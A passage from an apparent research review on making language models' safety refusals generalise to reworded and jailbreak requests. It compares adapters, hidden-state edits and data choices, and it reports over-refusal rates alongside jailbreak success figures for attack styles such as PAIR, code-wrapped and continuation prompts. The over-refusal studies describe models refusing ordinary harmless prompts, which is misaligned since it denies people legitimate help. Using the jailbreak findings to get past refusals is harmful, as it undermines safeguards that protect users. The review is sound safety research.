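The low-rank adapter cut Qwen's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 40.05% to 7.80% and lowered its maths score by one point. Full fine-tuning on the same examples cut compliance to 0.05% but lowered the maths score by almost eleven points. Adding ordinary instructions restored Llama's and Mistral's MMLU scores, but both models then answered far more harmful prompts than their adapter versions did.

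Adapters were much less effective with DPO. Qwen complied with 29.40% of the harmful prompts after adapter training and 15.95% after full fine-tuning on the same data. For Mistral, the figures were 40.00% and 0.05%. A low-rank update therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will generalise well.

### What the comparison holds equal

The adapters' learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times that of the full runs. One shared rate would also have been unfair, because Mou and colleagues found that full training destroyed abilities at high rates and adapters learned slowly at low ones. The better control is to search for each method's rate in the same way. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, did this for small models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning was 2 to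 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. The gap closed in the one architecture where they chose both rates by the same search. Their models classify prompts rather than answer them, but the result shows that the learning rate alone can create a difference of that size.

Mou and colleagues also did not train an adapter on the mixed data, so the table can't show whether ordinary instructions would have helped or hurt one.

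A more serious problem is that the runs stopped at very different levels of refusal. Some of the ability lost in full training may have been lost while reducing compliance from 8% to almost zero. A second experiment in the paper, which split the 15 attack types into three groups and trained on them in turn, allows a rough comparison at similar compliance. After three rounds of full DPO, Qwen complied with 21.35% of the WildJailbreak prompts and scored 69.75 on MMLU and 70.0 in maths. After two rounds of supervised adapter training, it complied with 21.70% and scored 70.00 on MMLU and 70.4 in maths. The adapter's advantage almost disappears here, although the two runs also differ in their training objective.

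The paper's largest gap is that it reports no over-refusal rate for any version, although the researchers noticed frequent refusals of harmless instructions when they read outputs from the fully trained models. They could have measured the rate with the WildJailbreak test set, which includes about 200 harmless prompts in the same elaborate style as the harmful ones. Every WildJailbreak figure in the paper is a multiple of 0.05%, or one prompt in 2,000, so the figures evidently cover only the harmful prompts.

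The MMLU scores partly fill this gap, but they don't separate lost knowledge from refusals or correct answers in the wrong format, because an answer counted only if it began with the correct letter. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34 after full training on safety data, while its programming score fell by only about two points. Since the model could still program, it probably hadn't forgotten most of what it knew, and more likely refused the questions or answered them in another form. The adapter seems to have avoided this on ordinary questions, but nobody tested it on harmless stories or role play.

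### Does orthogonality explain the result?

Mou and colleagues explain the adapter's advantage by the direction of its weight update. They decomposed both the original matrix W₀ and the update ΔW into singular directions and took the eight strongest input directions of each. If V₀ and V_Δ hold these directions as columns, the table

V_Δᵀ V₀

gives the cosine between every pair. The largest entry was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that adapters put safety in a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities.

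A largest entry below 0.1 is about what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The largest of 64 such cosines would usually be about 0.04, and the largest across all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model about 0.06. Adapters also start from random directions, because A is initialised randomly and the input directions of BA must lie in A's row space. If training moves A only a little, the update will be nearly orthogonal to the strongest directions of W₀ whatever the model has learned.

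The initial values can't explain everything, because adapters trained on finance and programming data overlapped more with W₀ than the safety adapter did. Those two adapters also did more harm to the model's general abilities, as the theory predicts, but three adapters are too few to establish a link between overlap and harm. Other research suggests the opposite. According to Alderete and colleagues, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds directions nearly orthogonal to the pretrained ones and showed that these directions cause forgetting.

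The paper's derivation also assumes that W₀ has almost no effect on inputs along V_Δ, which the measurement doesn't establish. The measurement covers only eight singular directions, and a typical weight matrix has thousands. Suppose W₀ multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 1, and ΔW responds only to the second. The update is then exactly orthogonal to the strongest direction of W₀. But W₀ still maps an input of (0, 3) to (0, 3), and the update adds to that same second number, so the two interfere.

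Even if orthogonality does protect abilities, it wouldn't explain why refusals generalise. As in the toy-language models, a paraphrase triggers the update only if it has a component along the update's input directions, and the angle between those directions and the strong directions of W₀ doesn't determine whether it does. An adapter could be perfectly orthogonal to the strong directions and still respond only to the word "frighten". The WildJailbreak results also give no sign that orthogonality helps refusals spread, since full training had the highest overlap and the lowest harmful compliance.

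The paper's measurements of hidden states are more relevant. Supervised adapter training moved the hidden states of jailbreak prompts further than full training did, and those of harmless prompts less. A developer would want this kind of selectivity, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the adapter may have been responding to the jailbreaks' style.

### One rank may be enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested low-rank adapters on three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They saved each model after every pass through the data and plotted safety against ability. This accounts for the choice of when to stop training better than comparing only the final models. Adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved much more of their performance in maths, science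 and programming.

They also ran training-time ablations on a 14-billion-parameter model. An adapter of rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and ability. Adapting the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers worked about as well as adapting all of them on two tests and slightly worse on two others, while adapting 16 early or late layers gave a clearly worse balance. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks did somewhat more damage to abilities, so rank 1 may not suit every model, but the 47-prompt experiment also produced similar curves with ranks 1 and 2.

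Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain why a spare rank can do harm with a simplified linear model. The fine-tuning data contain slight noise in the directions that the original task uses, and the correct fine-tuning answers ignore that noise. Full training to convergence therefore learns to erase those directions. A low-rank update has to spend its rank on the new task first and can erase only as many old directions as it has ranks left over. If the new task needs rank r₀ and the adapter has rank r, the loss on the original task is at most about

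C × (r − r₀) / D,

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero and D measures how many directions share the original task. With one rank too many, the bound is 83% of C when D is 1.2 but only 0.8% when D is 118.5. On this account, adapters work well when refusal is simple and the ability to be preserved is spread over many directions.

The simplified model assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, so it can't explain why they would. The researchers tested its prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, and the adapter's advantage disappeared. They suggest that following instructions takes fewer dimensions than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues found a large advantage in bigger instruction-following models, so model size or the choice of ability tests could also explain the missing advantage.

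This study provides little evidence about paraphrased requests. Its safety tests used harmful requests without jailbreak framing because the researchers regarded jailbreaks as a problem for other defences to address.

### Where the contrast is only notation

For a single layer, an adapter and an edit of the hidden states can be two ways of writing the same change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by W, and a trained module then applies a rank-r linear edit to the output. If U and V each have r columns,

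(I + UVᵀ)Wx = Wx + UVᵀWx = (W + UVᵀW)x.

The edit has the same effect as a weight update ΔW = UVᵀW, whose rank is at most r. For example, if W doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, it maps x = (1, 3) to (2, 3). An edit that adds the first output to the second then gives (2, 5). Changing W to also add twice the first input to the second output gives the same result, since 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

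If W is invertible, the converse also holds. Any adapter update BA can be written as

BA = (BAW⁻¹)W,

so it equals an edit of the output with U = B and Vᵀ = AW⁻¹. No experiment that looks only at the layer's inputs and outputs could tell the two apart.

The converse can fail when W discards information. In the earlier two-number example, based on the work of Jain and colleagues, W dropped the second number, so a harmful request at (3, 2) and a harmless one at (3, 0) both came out as (3, 0). An adapter on W can use the second number to separate them, but an edit after W can't, because the two requests are identical by then. In a transformer, the MLP's last matrix typically shortens a vector to about a quarter of its length, so an adapter on that matrix can use information that no edit of the matrix's output could recover.

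Adapters and hidden-state edits should therefore be compared by where they act, what training can adjust and how training reaches its result. One difference in location comes from the skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output. Adila and colleagues write the result as x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is the features the MLP computes. Changing W₂ alters only the second term, while a linear edit after the addition applies the same transformation to both. Each method can therefore make some changes that the other can't, even at the same rank.

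An adapter normally acts on every token of the prompt and the reply, while a hidden-state edit can act on just one position.

Even two exactly equivalent forms can learn different updates. The edit has VᵀW in place of A, so a small training step in V changes this product most in the directions that W amplifies, while a step in A has no such bias. Training both forms with the same data, rank and learning rate could therefore produce models that refuse different paraphrases.

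The equivalence also requires the edit to depend on the hidden state. The simplest edits don't, because they add the same vector to every prompt. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) turns adapters into such vectors by calculating how each hidden state would respond to the adapter at low strength, then averaging over many prompts. The paper proves that the error is small when the response is nearly linear and varies little from prompt to prompt. But a refusal adapter's response should vary, since it needs to affect harmful prompts more than harmless ones. If an adapter moves harmful prompts by 8 units towards refusal and harmless ones by 0, the average over equal numbers of each moves both by 4.

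### Training an edit of the hidden states

Refusals can also spread widely when no original weight changes. In *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), the trained module replaces a hidden state h with

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b),

where the correction has rank 8. The researchers put one such module after every second layer of two Llama models and applied it only at the last token of the prompt. They trained the modules on 10,000 WildJailbreak prompts, including harmless prompts in the elaborate style, then tested the models on 2,000 new harmful prompts and 221 harmless ones of the same kind.

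They also transferred each edit to the other model without retraining it. To do this, they recorded both models' hidden states on 1,030 general prompts and fitted linear maps between them. One map converts the receiving model's hidden state into the original model's space, the original module computes its correction, and the other map converts the correction back. All figures in the table are percentages.

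| Model and edit | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 31.30 | 3.17 |
| 3B, edit trained on it | 12.20 | 8.60 |
| 3B, edit from the 8B model | 16.4 | 14.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 36.85 | 1.36 |
| 8B, edit trained on it | 28.55 | 2.26 |
| 8B, edit from the 3B model | 20.40 | 4.52 |

A change at one token position cut the smaller model's harmful compliance by more than half, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms at the end of the prompt. The over-refusal figures are unusually informative because people checked the replies and the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in style. After training, the smaller model refused more of the harmless prompts but still answered over 90% of them, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse elaborate wording.

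More training did not always help. At one point during training, the 3B model's compliance was only 5.65%, less than half its final rate. Choosing that version based on the test prompts would overstate how well the method works, so the final figures are safer to use.

The transfers worked, which suggests that the two models have similar representations of whatever the edit responds to. The 3B model's edit reduced the 8B model's compliance more than the 8B model's own edit did, but it also made the 8B model refuse ten harmless prompts instead of five. Both models belong to the Llama family, so this is weak evidence about models from different developers.

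*Command-V* doesn't include a LoRA adapter trained on the same data, and results from other papers can't substitute for one. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 36.85% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts in *Command-V* but 18.30% in the tests by Mou and colleagues. Differences in the judge or the sampling settings must account for much of this gap, which is large enough that it could easily hide or create a difference between two training methods.

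### Adapters that bring answered prompts closer to refused ones

An adapter can also train on a target inside the network, with no refusal text at all. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did this with WildJailbreak prompts and Llama-3.1-8B. They divided the prompts into those the model had answered and those it had refused. A sparse autoencoder then expressed the last token's hidden state at layer 19 as a set of features, or concepts. For each prompt that the model had answered, the training loss was the squared distance between its features and the average features of the refused prompts:

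loss = ‖z(answered prompt) − average z(refused prompts)‖².

The adapters could change only the attention matrices before layer 19, so this experiment updates weights to produce a chosen change in the embedding. On 1,988 test prompts, harmful compliance fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

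These results are strong for a method that never shows the model a refusal. They fit the idea that a jailbreak succeeds by moving a prompt away from the region where the model refuses, and that moving it back restores the refusal. The paper proposes, more specifically, that successful jailbreaks activate distracting concepts. Jailbreaks that the model answered activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 concepts most closely correlated with success, while those it refused activated 5.3. But the researchers picked those 100 because of that correlation, so some difference was inevitable.

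The paper reports that 90.39% of the jailbreaks that had worked before no longer did. That would leave about 4% of all test prompts receiving harmful answers, but the final rate was 7%. If both figures describe the same replies, the model must have answered roughly 50 prompts that it had previously refused. Randomness in the replies could explain some of these.

Suresh and colleagues also used this method to train the model to represent error-filled speech transcripts more like clean text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.45% to 58.33%, but accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 59.97% to 67.88%, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with correcting the noise. The jailbreak experiment needs similar controls. Training the same adapters on the same prompts with ordinary refusals would show whether the target inside the network adds anything. Testing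 them on the untouched harmless prompts in WildJailbreak would show whether they make the model more likely to refuse any prompt in that style.

### Switching an adapter off

A researcher can switch an adapter off and recover the original model exactly. Fully switching off an adapter trained to refuse is uninformative because this must remove every refusal the adapter added, but a researcher can learn more by switching it off partially.

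Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether a model's recognition of harm survives later fine-tuning. Their method interrupts a reply at intervals and inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A simple classifier then reads the hidden state at one of these tokens and stops the reply if the reply appears harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B with adapters, using either ordinary instructions or harmful answers. They kept the adapter on while the model wrote its reply, but ran the check at the inserted tokens with the adapter either on or off.

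When the model had already begun a harmful reply, the classifier stopped it almost equally often in both conditions. Results on jailbreak prompts varied more. After 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, one automated attack got past Gemma's check 34% of the time with the adapter on and 16% with it off. After 500 steps, optimised strings got past it 18% of the time with the adapter on and 36% with it off. Zhang and colleagues describe a modest but consistent benefit from switching the adapter off, but in these results switching it off helped against the first attack and hurt against the second. Each figure is based on only about 50 prompts.

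The test shows that the harm signal remains readable after this kind of fine-tuning. It provides weaker evidence about what the adapter does, because the "off" condition probably didn't remove the adapter's influence. The method normally reuses stored attention results for the earlier tokens, which the model would have computed with the adapter on. The adapters in this test also came from later fine-tuning and had no part in teaching the models to refuse.

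*SaLoRA* (2025) trained a classifier to separate harmful from safe exchanges using the attention outputs of the original Llama-2-7B chat model. After adapter fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. The signal that separates the two kinds of exchange may shift at some positions in the network and stay the same at others. If so, a failed classifier doesn't show that the model has stopped recognising harm.

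An equivalent test for refusal training would switch a refusal adapter off for the prompt's tokens but leave it on for the reply, then do the reverse. If refusals of reworded requests disappeared only when the adapter was off for the prompt, the adapter would be causing those refusals by changing how the model processes the request.

### Training an adapter, an edit and both

The direct way to compare an adapter with a hidden-state edit is to train each alone and then both together on the same data. Adila and colleagues did this for three models on maths and reasoning tasks. I know of no equivalent study of refusals, though one may exist.

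Their results show that such a study would have to control for overlap between what the adapter and the edit learn. When the researchers trained the two together without restrictions, the pair did better than either part alone in only three of nine combinations of model and task. The adapter and the edit had learned much the same change, as expected of components that can partly replace each other. When the researchers forced the edit's output to be perpendicular to the adapter's, the pair did better than either part in six of the nine.

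But a pair also has more trainable parameters than either part alone. The restricted pair did better than a single rank-16 adapter, which had slightly more parameters, in five of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points. It tied in one and did worse in three, once by 5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of combining the two could therefore come from extra capacity. A two-by-two experiment on refusals, with each component present or absent, would also need a larger adapter as a control.

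## Which parts of the safety data the model learns from

Two models with identical adapters can still learn different refusals if their training examples differ. Each safety example pairs a specific wording of a harmful request with a specific wording of a refusal, sometimes including a reason. Training can make refusal depend on almost any regularity in these examples. Researchers use training-time ablations of the data to find out which regularities matter.

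An example with made-up numbers shows how changing the training data can change what a model refuses. Suppose a model has been trained to refuse a request for a letter that frightens a neighbour into moving. It gives a prompt 3 points for mentioning a letter to a neighbour and 1 point for asking for a threat, and it refuses any prompt that scores 2 or more.

| Request | Points | Points with the weights swapped |
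|---|---|---|
| The original threatening letter | 4 | 4 |
| A friendly letter to a neighbour about a hedge | 3 | 1 |
| The same threat, requested in other words | 1 | 3 |

With the first weights, the model refuses the harmless letter about the hedge and writes the reworded threat. Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors, because the letter scores higher than the threat. A threshold of 1 blocks both, and a threshold of 3.5 allows both. Swapping the weights corrects both errors with the threshold still at 2. Lowering the threshold and swapping the weights can both stop the threat, so only the over-refusal rate can distinguish them.

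### Harmless wording that becomes a cue

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traced over-refusal to the harmless wording in harmful training prompts. It calls such wording a refusal trigger once it starts to elicit refusals. For example, in a request for help with a fake testimonial video, "Can you help me" and "create a video" could both become triggers.

To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt without the harm, keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. Their training loss was

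α × (loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts).

A version of Llama 3 that answers almost everything initially refused only 3.63% of the rewrites. After training on harmful prompts alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. When harmless examples received 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.37%, but only 45.38% of looser rewrites that dropped many of the original details.

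The main ablation kept the harmful examples and changed the harmless ones. One harmless set had about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, and the other had 248 examples built from the triggers. The table shows over-refusal on three kinds of harmless prompt and harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and harmless data | General chat | School maths | OR-Bench | Harmful compliance |
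|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.00 | 0.00 | 16.83 | 85.71 |
| Llama 3, 22,000 generic | 57.22 | 95.75 | 99.85 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3, 248 matched | 21.11 | 0.99 | 59.21 | 7.95 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.33 | 0.00 | 10.39 | 90.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 22,000 generic | 43.33 | 30.40 | 99.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 248 matched | 15.00 | 0.00 | 51.55 | 4.85 |

The matched examples caused far less over-refusal than a generic set about 90 times as large. The paper says they brought over-refusal below its original level, but its figures show an increase for general chat and OR-Bench.

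A further test suggests that the improvement came from the close match. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with the looser rewrites, Llama's over-refusal on general chat rose from 21.11% to 60.34%, slightly above the rate with 22,000 generic examples, while harmful compliance fell from 7.95% to 4.23%. Matching therefore reduces over-refusal partly by making the model more willing to answer in general. The gap in harmful compliance was larger with reinforcement learning, at 25.33% with the matched set and 8.22% with the generic set.

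The biggest doubt concerns the generic runs, where the model oddly refused 95.75% of school maths problems after training on thousands of ordinary instructions with answers. The researchers note that words such as "inject" and "drop" are harmless in database queries but alarming elsewhere, but this doesn't explain why the model refused maths problems. If the generic run was longer and repeated the small harmful set many more times, the comparison would be unfair to generic data. The judge also only searched for stock refusal phrases, so it would have counted a lecture without one as compliance.

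The same cue could also lead the model to comply with harmful requests. If refusal depends partly on "create a video", the model may be less likely to refuse a request for the same fake testimonial that never mentions a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* did not measure this. It reworded only harmless prompts, and its harmful tests used new requests instead of training requests with the cue removed. Matched examples should help the model refuse such paraphrases, because they leave harm as the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but this remains a prediction.

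### Reasons without the refusal statement

The wording of the refusal matters as well as the wording of the request. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. These responses were refusal statements ("I can't help with that"), reasons for refusing, or both. The table gives percentages for two of the four models.

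| Model and response | Harmful compliance, direct | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement only | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 2 | 19 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B, statement only | 5 | 33 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B, reasons only | 4 | 16 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B, both | 1 | 16 | 51 |

Training on reasons instead of statements reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, which changing the refusal threshold can't do. In Mistral, it halved compliance with WildJailbreak's elaborate prompts and cut over-refusal from 44% to 25%. Training on both reasons and statements kept the resistance to jailbreaks but brought back the over-refusal. The reasons seem to help the model refuse disguised requests, while the statements make it refuse harmless ones too.

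When the researchers cut each reason to its first sentence, the average response was 98 characters long, close to the 89 characters of a bare statement. Over-refusal still stayed well below the statement-only level in all four models, so response length doesn't explain the benefit of including reasons. The benefit also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

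Specific reasons led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than vague ones. Llama refused 20% of the XSTest prompts when the reason named the requested action, compared with 34% when it referred only to "this kind of behaviour". Harmful compliance was slightly higher with specific reasons, at 4% against 3% on direct requests and 5% against 2% on a second set, so the drop in refusals may partly reflect lower general caution.

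The main doubt is again that XSTest's harmless prompts are plainly worded, so they don't test how a model trained on reasons would treat a harmless story or role play. Even after training on specific reasons, Llama did not fully answer 20% of these prompts, and Mistral did not fully answer 17%. These figures include partial answers, which the judge counted as refusals.

### Repeated openings and template diversity

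Much of the harm done by the refusal statement seems to come from its position and repetition. Moving the statement from the start of the response to the middle lowered Llama's over-refusal from 61% to 42%, and moving it to the end lowered over-refusal to 40%.

The researchers then removed the refusal statement and began every reason with "Thank you for asking!" Over-refusal was 56%, almost as high as with the statement, although the phrase doesn't express a refusal. The fixed opening probably marked the safety responses as a separate class. The model could then learn to produce that opening in response to superficial features of a prompt, and the rest of the refusal would follow. Using 15 different refusal statements reduced over-refusal from 61% to 45%, still well above the 29% for reasons alone.

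*Refuse without Refusal* also tested whether a single word could become a cue for refusal. The researchers trained five models on the same harmful requests with reasons, but for each model they added the refusal statement only where the request contained one chosen word. Each word appeared in about 51 of the 256 requests. The model for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%, while the other four models stayed at 88% or 90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where answers fell from 60% to 36% in the matching model but also fell to 42% in the other four. With 50 prompts per word, that 6-point difference is three prompts.

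*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects repetitive templates with a change in the hidden states. In WildJailbreak's safety responses, 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in responses to general instructions. Two other safety datasets were less repetitive than WildJailbreak, at 10.3% and 15.2%.

They then looked at how the hidden states varied from prompt to prompt. If σ₁², σ₂² and so on measure the variance along each principal component, the share in the first k components is

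C = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

Liu and colleagues report that more safety data concentrated the variance in a few components. If three components have variances of 8, 1 and 1, for example, the first holds 80% of the total. As the safety share of the training data rose from 0% to 40%, over-refusal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 63% to 84%, and it reached 97% with safety data alone.

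This is weak evidence about templates, because the experiment varied the amount of safety data and not its diversity, and most of the over-refusal occurred even without safety data. As a remedy, the researchers propose an extra training loss to penalise concentrated variance, but the formula they give is −C, so minimising it would make the variance more concentrated. Over-refusal still fell by 35 points with this loss. Either the formula has the wrong sign or concentration doesn't cause over-refusal in the way they propose.

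### Refusals after the opening words

Safety data nearly always place the refusal at the start of the response, and models follow this pattern closely. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. The model began a refusal within its first five tokens 478 times and at a later point only twice.

*HARC* found that the harm signal from a disguised request often returns only after the model has begun to answer, so a model that refuses only at the start may answer a harmful paraphrase.

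Yuan and colleagues tried two changes to the training. The first inserts the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and trains the model to follow it with a refusal. The second trains the model to produce "sorry" after every token of a harmful answer. If q is the request, r the refusal and a the harmful answer, the combined loss is

−log P(r | q, first k tokens of a) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, first t − 1 tokens of a).

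The harmful text serves only as context and is excluded from the loss, so the model is not trained to write it. The table gives harmful compliance rates for Llama-3-70B, in per cent. "Code" prompts hide the request in an unfinished program, and "continuation" prompts present it as text to complete instead of a chat message. The last column is the average over all six attacks.

| Training | Code | PAIR | Continuation | Average |
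|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 86.0 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| With harmful openings | 88.0 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| With both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Training on harmful openings helped greatly with continuation prompts but not with the reworded requests from PAIR. Training on "sorry" at every position more than halved compliance with the PAIR requests. Compliance with them was still 72.0% after DPO on the same safe and harmful responses, so including harmful answers in the data was not enough by itself.

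With "sorry" at every position, the trained model refused after the thirtieth token in 22.3% of its safe responses. These refusals usually came before any harmful step, since a stricter count that treated any such step as a failure raised average compliance only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

The ablation changes both the amount of refusal training and its position. A 200-token harmful answer supplies 200 "sorry" targets, whereas an ordinary example supplies one refusal. A control with the same number of extra targets at the start of the response would separate the two effects.

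This concern is serious because over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, so the combined method had made the model much more likely to refuse overall. Yuan and colleagues then added 200 XSTest examples to the training data and tested on the rest. Over-refusal fell to 18.0%, while average harmful compliance rose only to 13.2%, far below the original 70.6%. A threshold shift alone wouldn't produce such a large gain at nearly the same over-refusal rate. However, the model had been trained on prompts from the same test, so its over-refusal on other harmless prompts could be higher.

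### From pointing to answering

A request can keep its wording and still fall outside the safety data if it asks for a different kind of output. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take an image and reply either in text or with coordinates that mark something in the image. A model might refuse to say which object would injure a passer-by if it fell off a conveyor belt, but mark that object when asked to point to it.

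They built 15,401 such pairs and tested five models. On requests for direct harm, the models refused an average of 62.9% of the questions but only 19.4% of the matching requests to point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, refusing 93.6% of the questions and 74.1% of the requests to point. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before answering. On requests that relied on social stereotypes, it leaned towards refusal in its reasoning 64.5% of the time, but still marked a target in over 99% of cases. So this model often recognised the harm but did not refuse.

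The researchers next fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on safety data in one form, the other or both. The safety data included refusals as well as harmless requests with answers. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests about direct harm and about physical danger, a topic absent from training. It also shows over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions about images that look risky. All figures are percentages.

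| Safety data | Pointing, direct harm | Pointing, danger | Questions, direct harm | Questions, danger | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Questions | 1.8 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Pointing | 94.2 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 84.8 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 24.7 |

Refusals carried over from pointing requests to questions, but not from questions to pointing requests. However, the two conditions were far from equal, because the pointing data had 100 refusals on two topics and the question data had 20 on one. Both conditions also kept 1,548 ordinary pointing examples to preserve the model's ability to locate things, so every pointing example in the question condition taught the model to comply. The pointing condition had no harmless questions to keep refusals from spreading to questions, and over-refusal reached 55.0%.

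Another training run in the paper gives stronger evidence that refusals transfer from pointing to questions. It used 300 pointing refusals, no question refusals, and 1,000 harmless questions with answers. Refusals still rose from 78.0% to 86.8% on harmful questions about direct harm and from 45.7% to 88.4% on those about danger. Over-refusal was 27.0%, about the same as in the question condition, so the transfer is probably not just general caution.

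The failure in the other direction is less certain. Shayegani and colleagues argue that the amount of data can't explain it, because the same 20 refusals were enough to raise refusals of questions. But the original model already refused 78.0% of the questions about direct harm and only 9.7% of the requests to point. Twenty examples may be enough to strengthen a tendency the model already has, but too few to create a new one alongside 1,548 examples of compliance. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of refusals and give each form the same number of harmless examples.

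Refusals transferred more easily between topics. After training on direct harm alone, in both forms, the model refused 73.4% of the stereotype-based requests to point, up from 15.0%. It also refused 82.9% of those about danger, more than the model trained on both topics did. After training on stereotypes alone, the model refused only 25.6% of the requests about danger. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

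### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Ordinary refusal training rewards the model for classifying a request correctly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of this failing when a request is reworded. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

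OpenAI's alternative scores the reply for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1, and uses the product as the reward:

reward = h × s.

A full answer to a dangerous request might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 would earn 0.2, while general safety advice with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The best reply therefore depends on what the text would let someone do, and the model can give limited help when the user's purpose is unclear.

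OpenAI compared the two approaches in a pair of internal models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer when the request could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. It was about equally safe overall on clearly benign or malicious requests, though slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

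Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts on replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. It matters that the reviewers had not seen the policy because OpenAI had also revised its rules on illegal activity, and an automatic judge applying the new rules could favour a model trained on them.

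OpenAI didn't systematically reword the same requests, which is the main weakness of this evidence on rewording. Prompts with an unclear purpose are the closest substitute, since many harmful paraphrases hide the user's intent. The result suggests that training on the content of the answer helps with such prompts, but it doesn't show how much that training reduces the model's dependence on wording.

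### Wider refusals or a lower threshold

Adding refusals without enough harmless examples mostly lowers the model's threshold for refusing. Raising the share of past-tense refusals had this effect, and Shayegani and colleagues saw an extreme case when they removed the harmless examples from the safety data. Their model then refused at least 99.8% of harmful requests to point, but it also refused every harmless request in the set about stereotypes.

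The best evidence for wider generalisation comes from training changes that add information about harm or cover a new situation. Including reasons helped refusals generalise to elaborate jailbreaks and caused no more over-refusal than bare statements did. Training the model to refuse at any point in a response helped with reworded requests, because the model could act on harm that became clear late. The size of that benefit is uncertain until someone controls for the number of refusal targets. Pointing refusals generalised to questions and to a topic absent from training. Safe-completion training also seems to do more than shift the threshold for refusing, because it improved safety on ambiguous requests while making replies more helpful.

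Matched harmless examples and less uniform openings mainly stop refusals from spreading to harmless prompts, and there is little sign that they help a model refuse more of the harmful ones. A developer probably needs both these changes and ones that broaden refusals of harmful requests. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to refuse at any point in a response, refusals spread widely, but over-refusal returned to its original level only after they added harmless examples that resembled harmful requests.

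## How to design an ablation study of refusal generalisation

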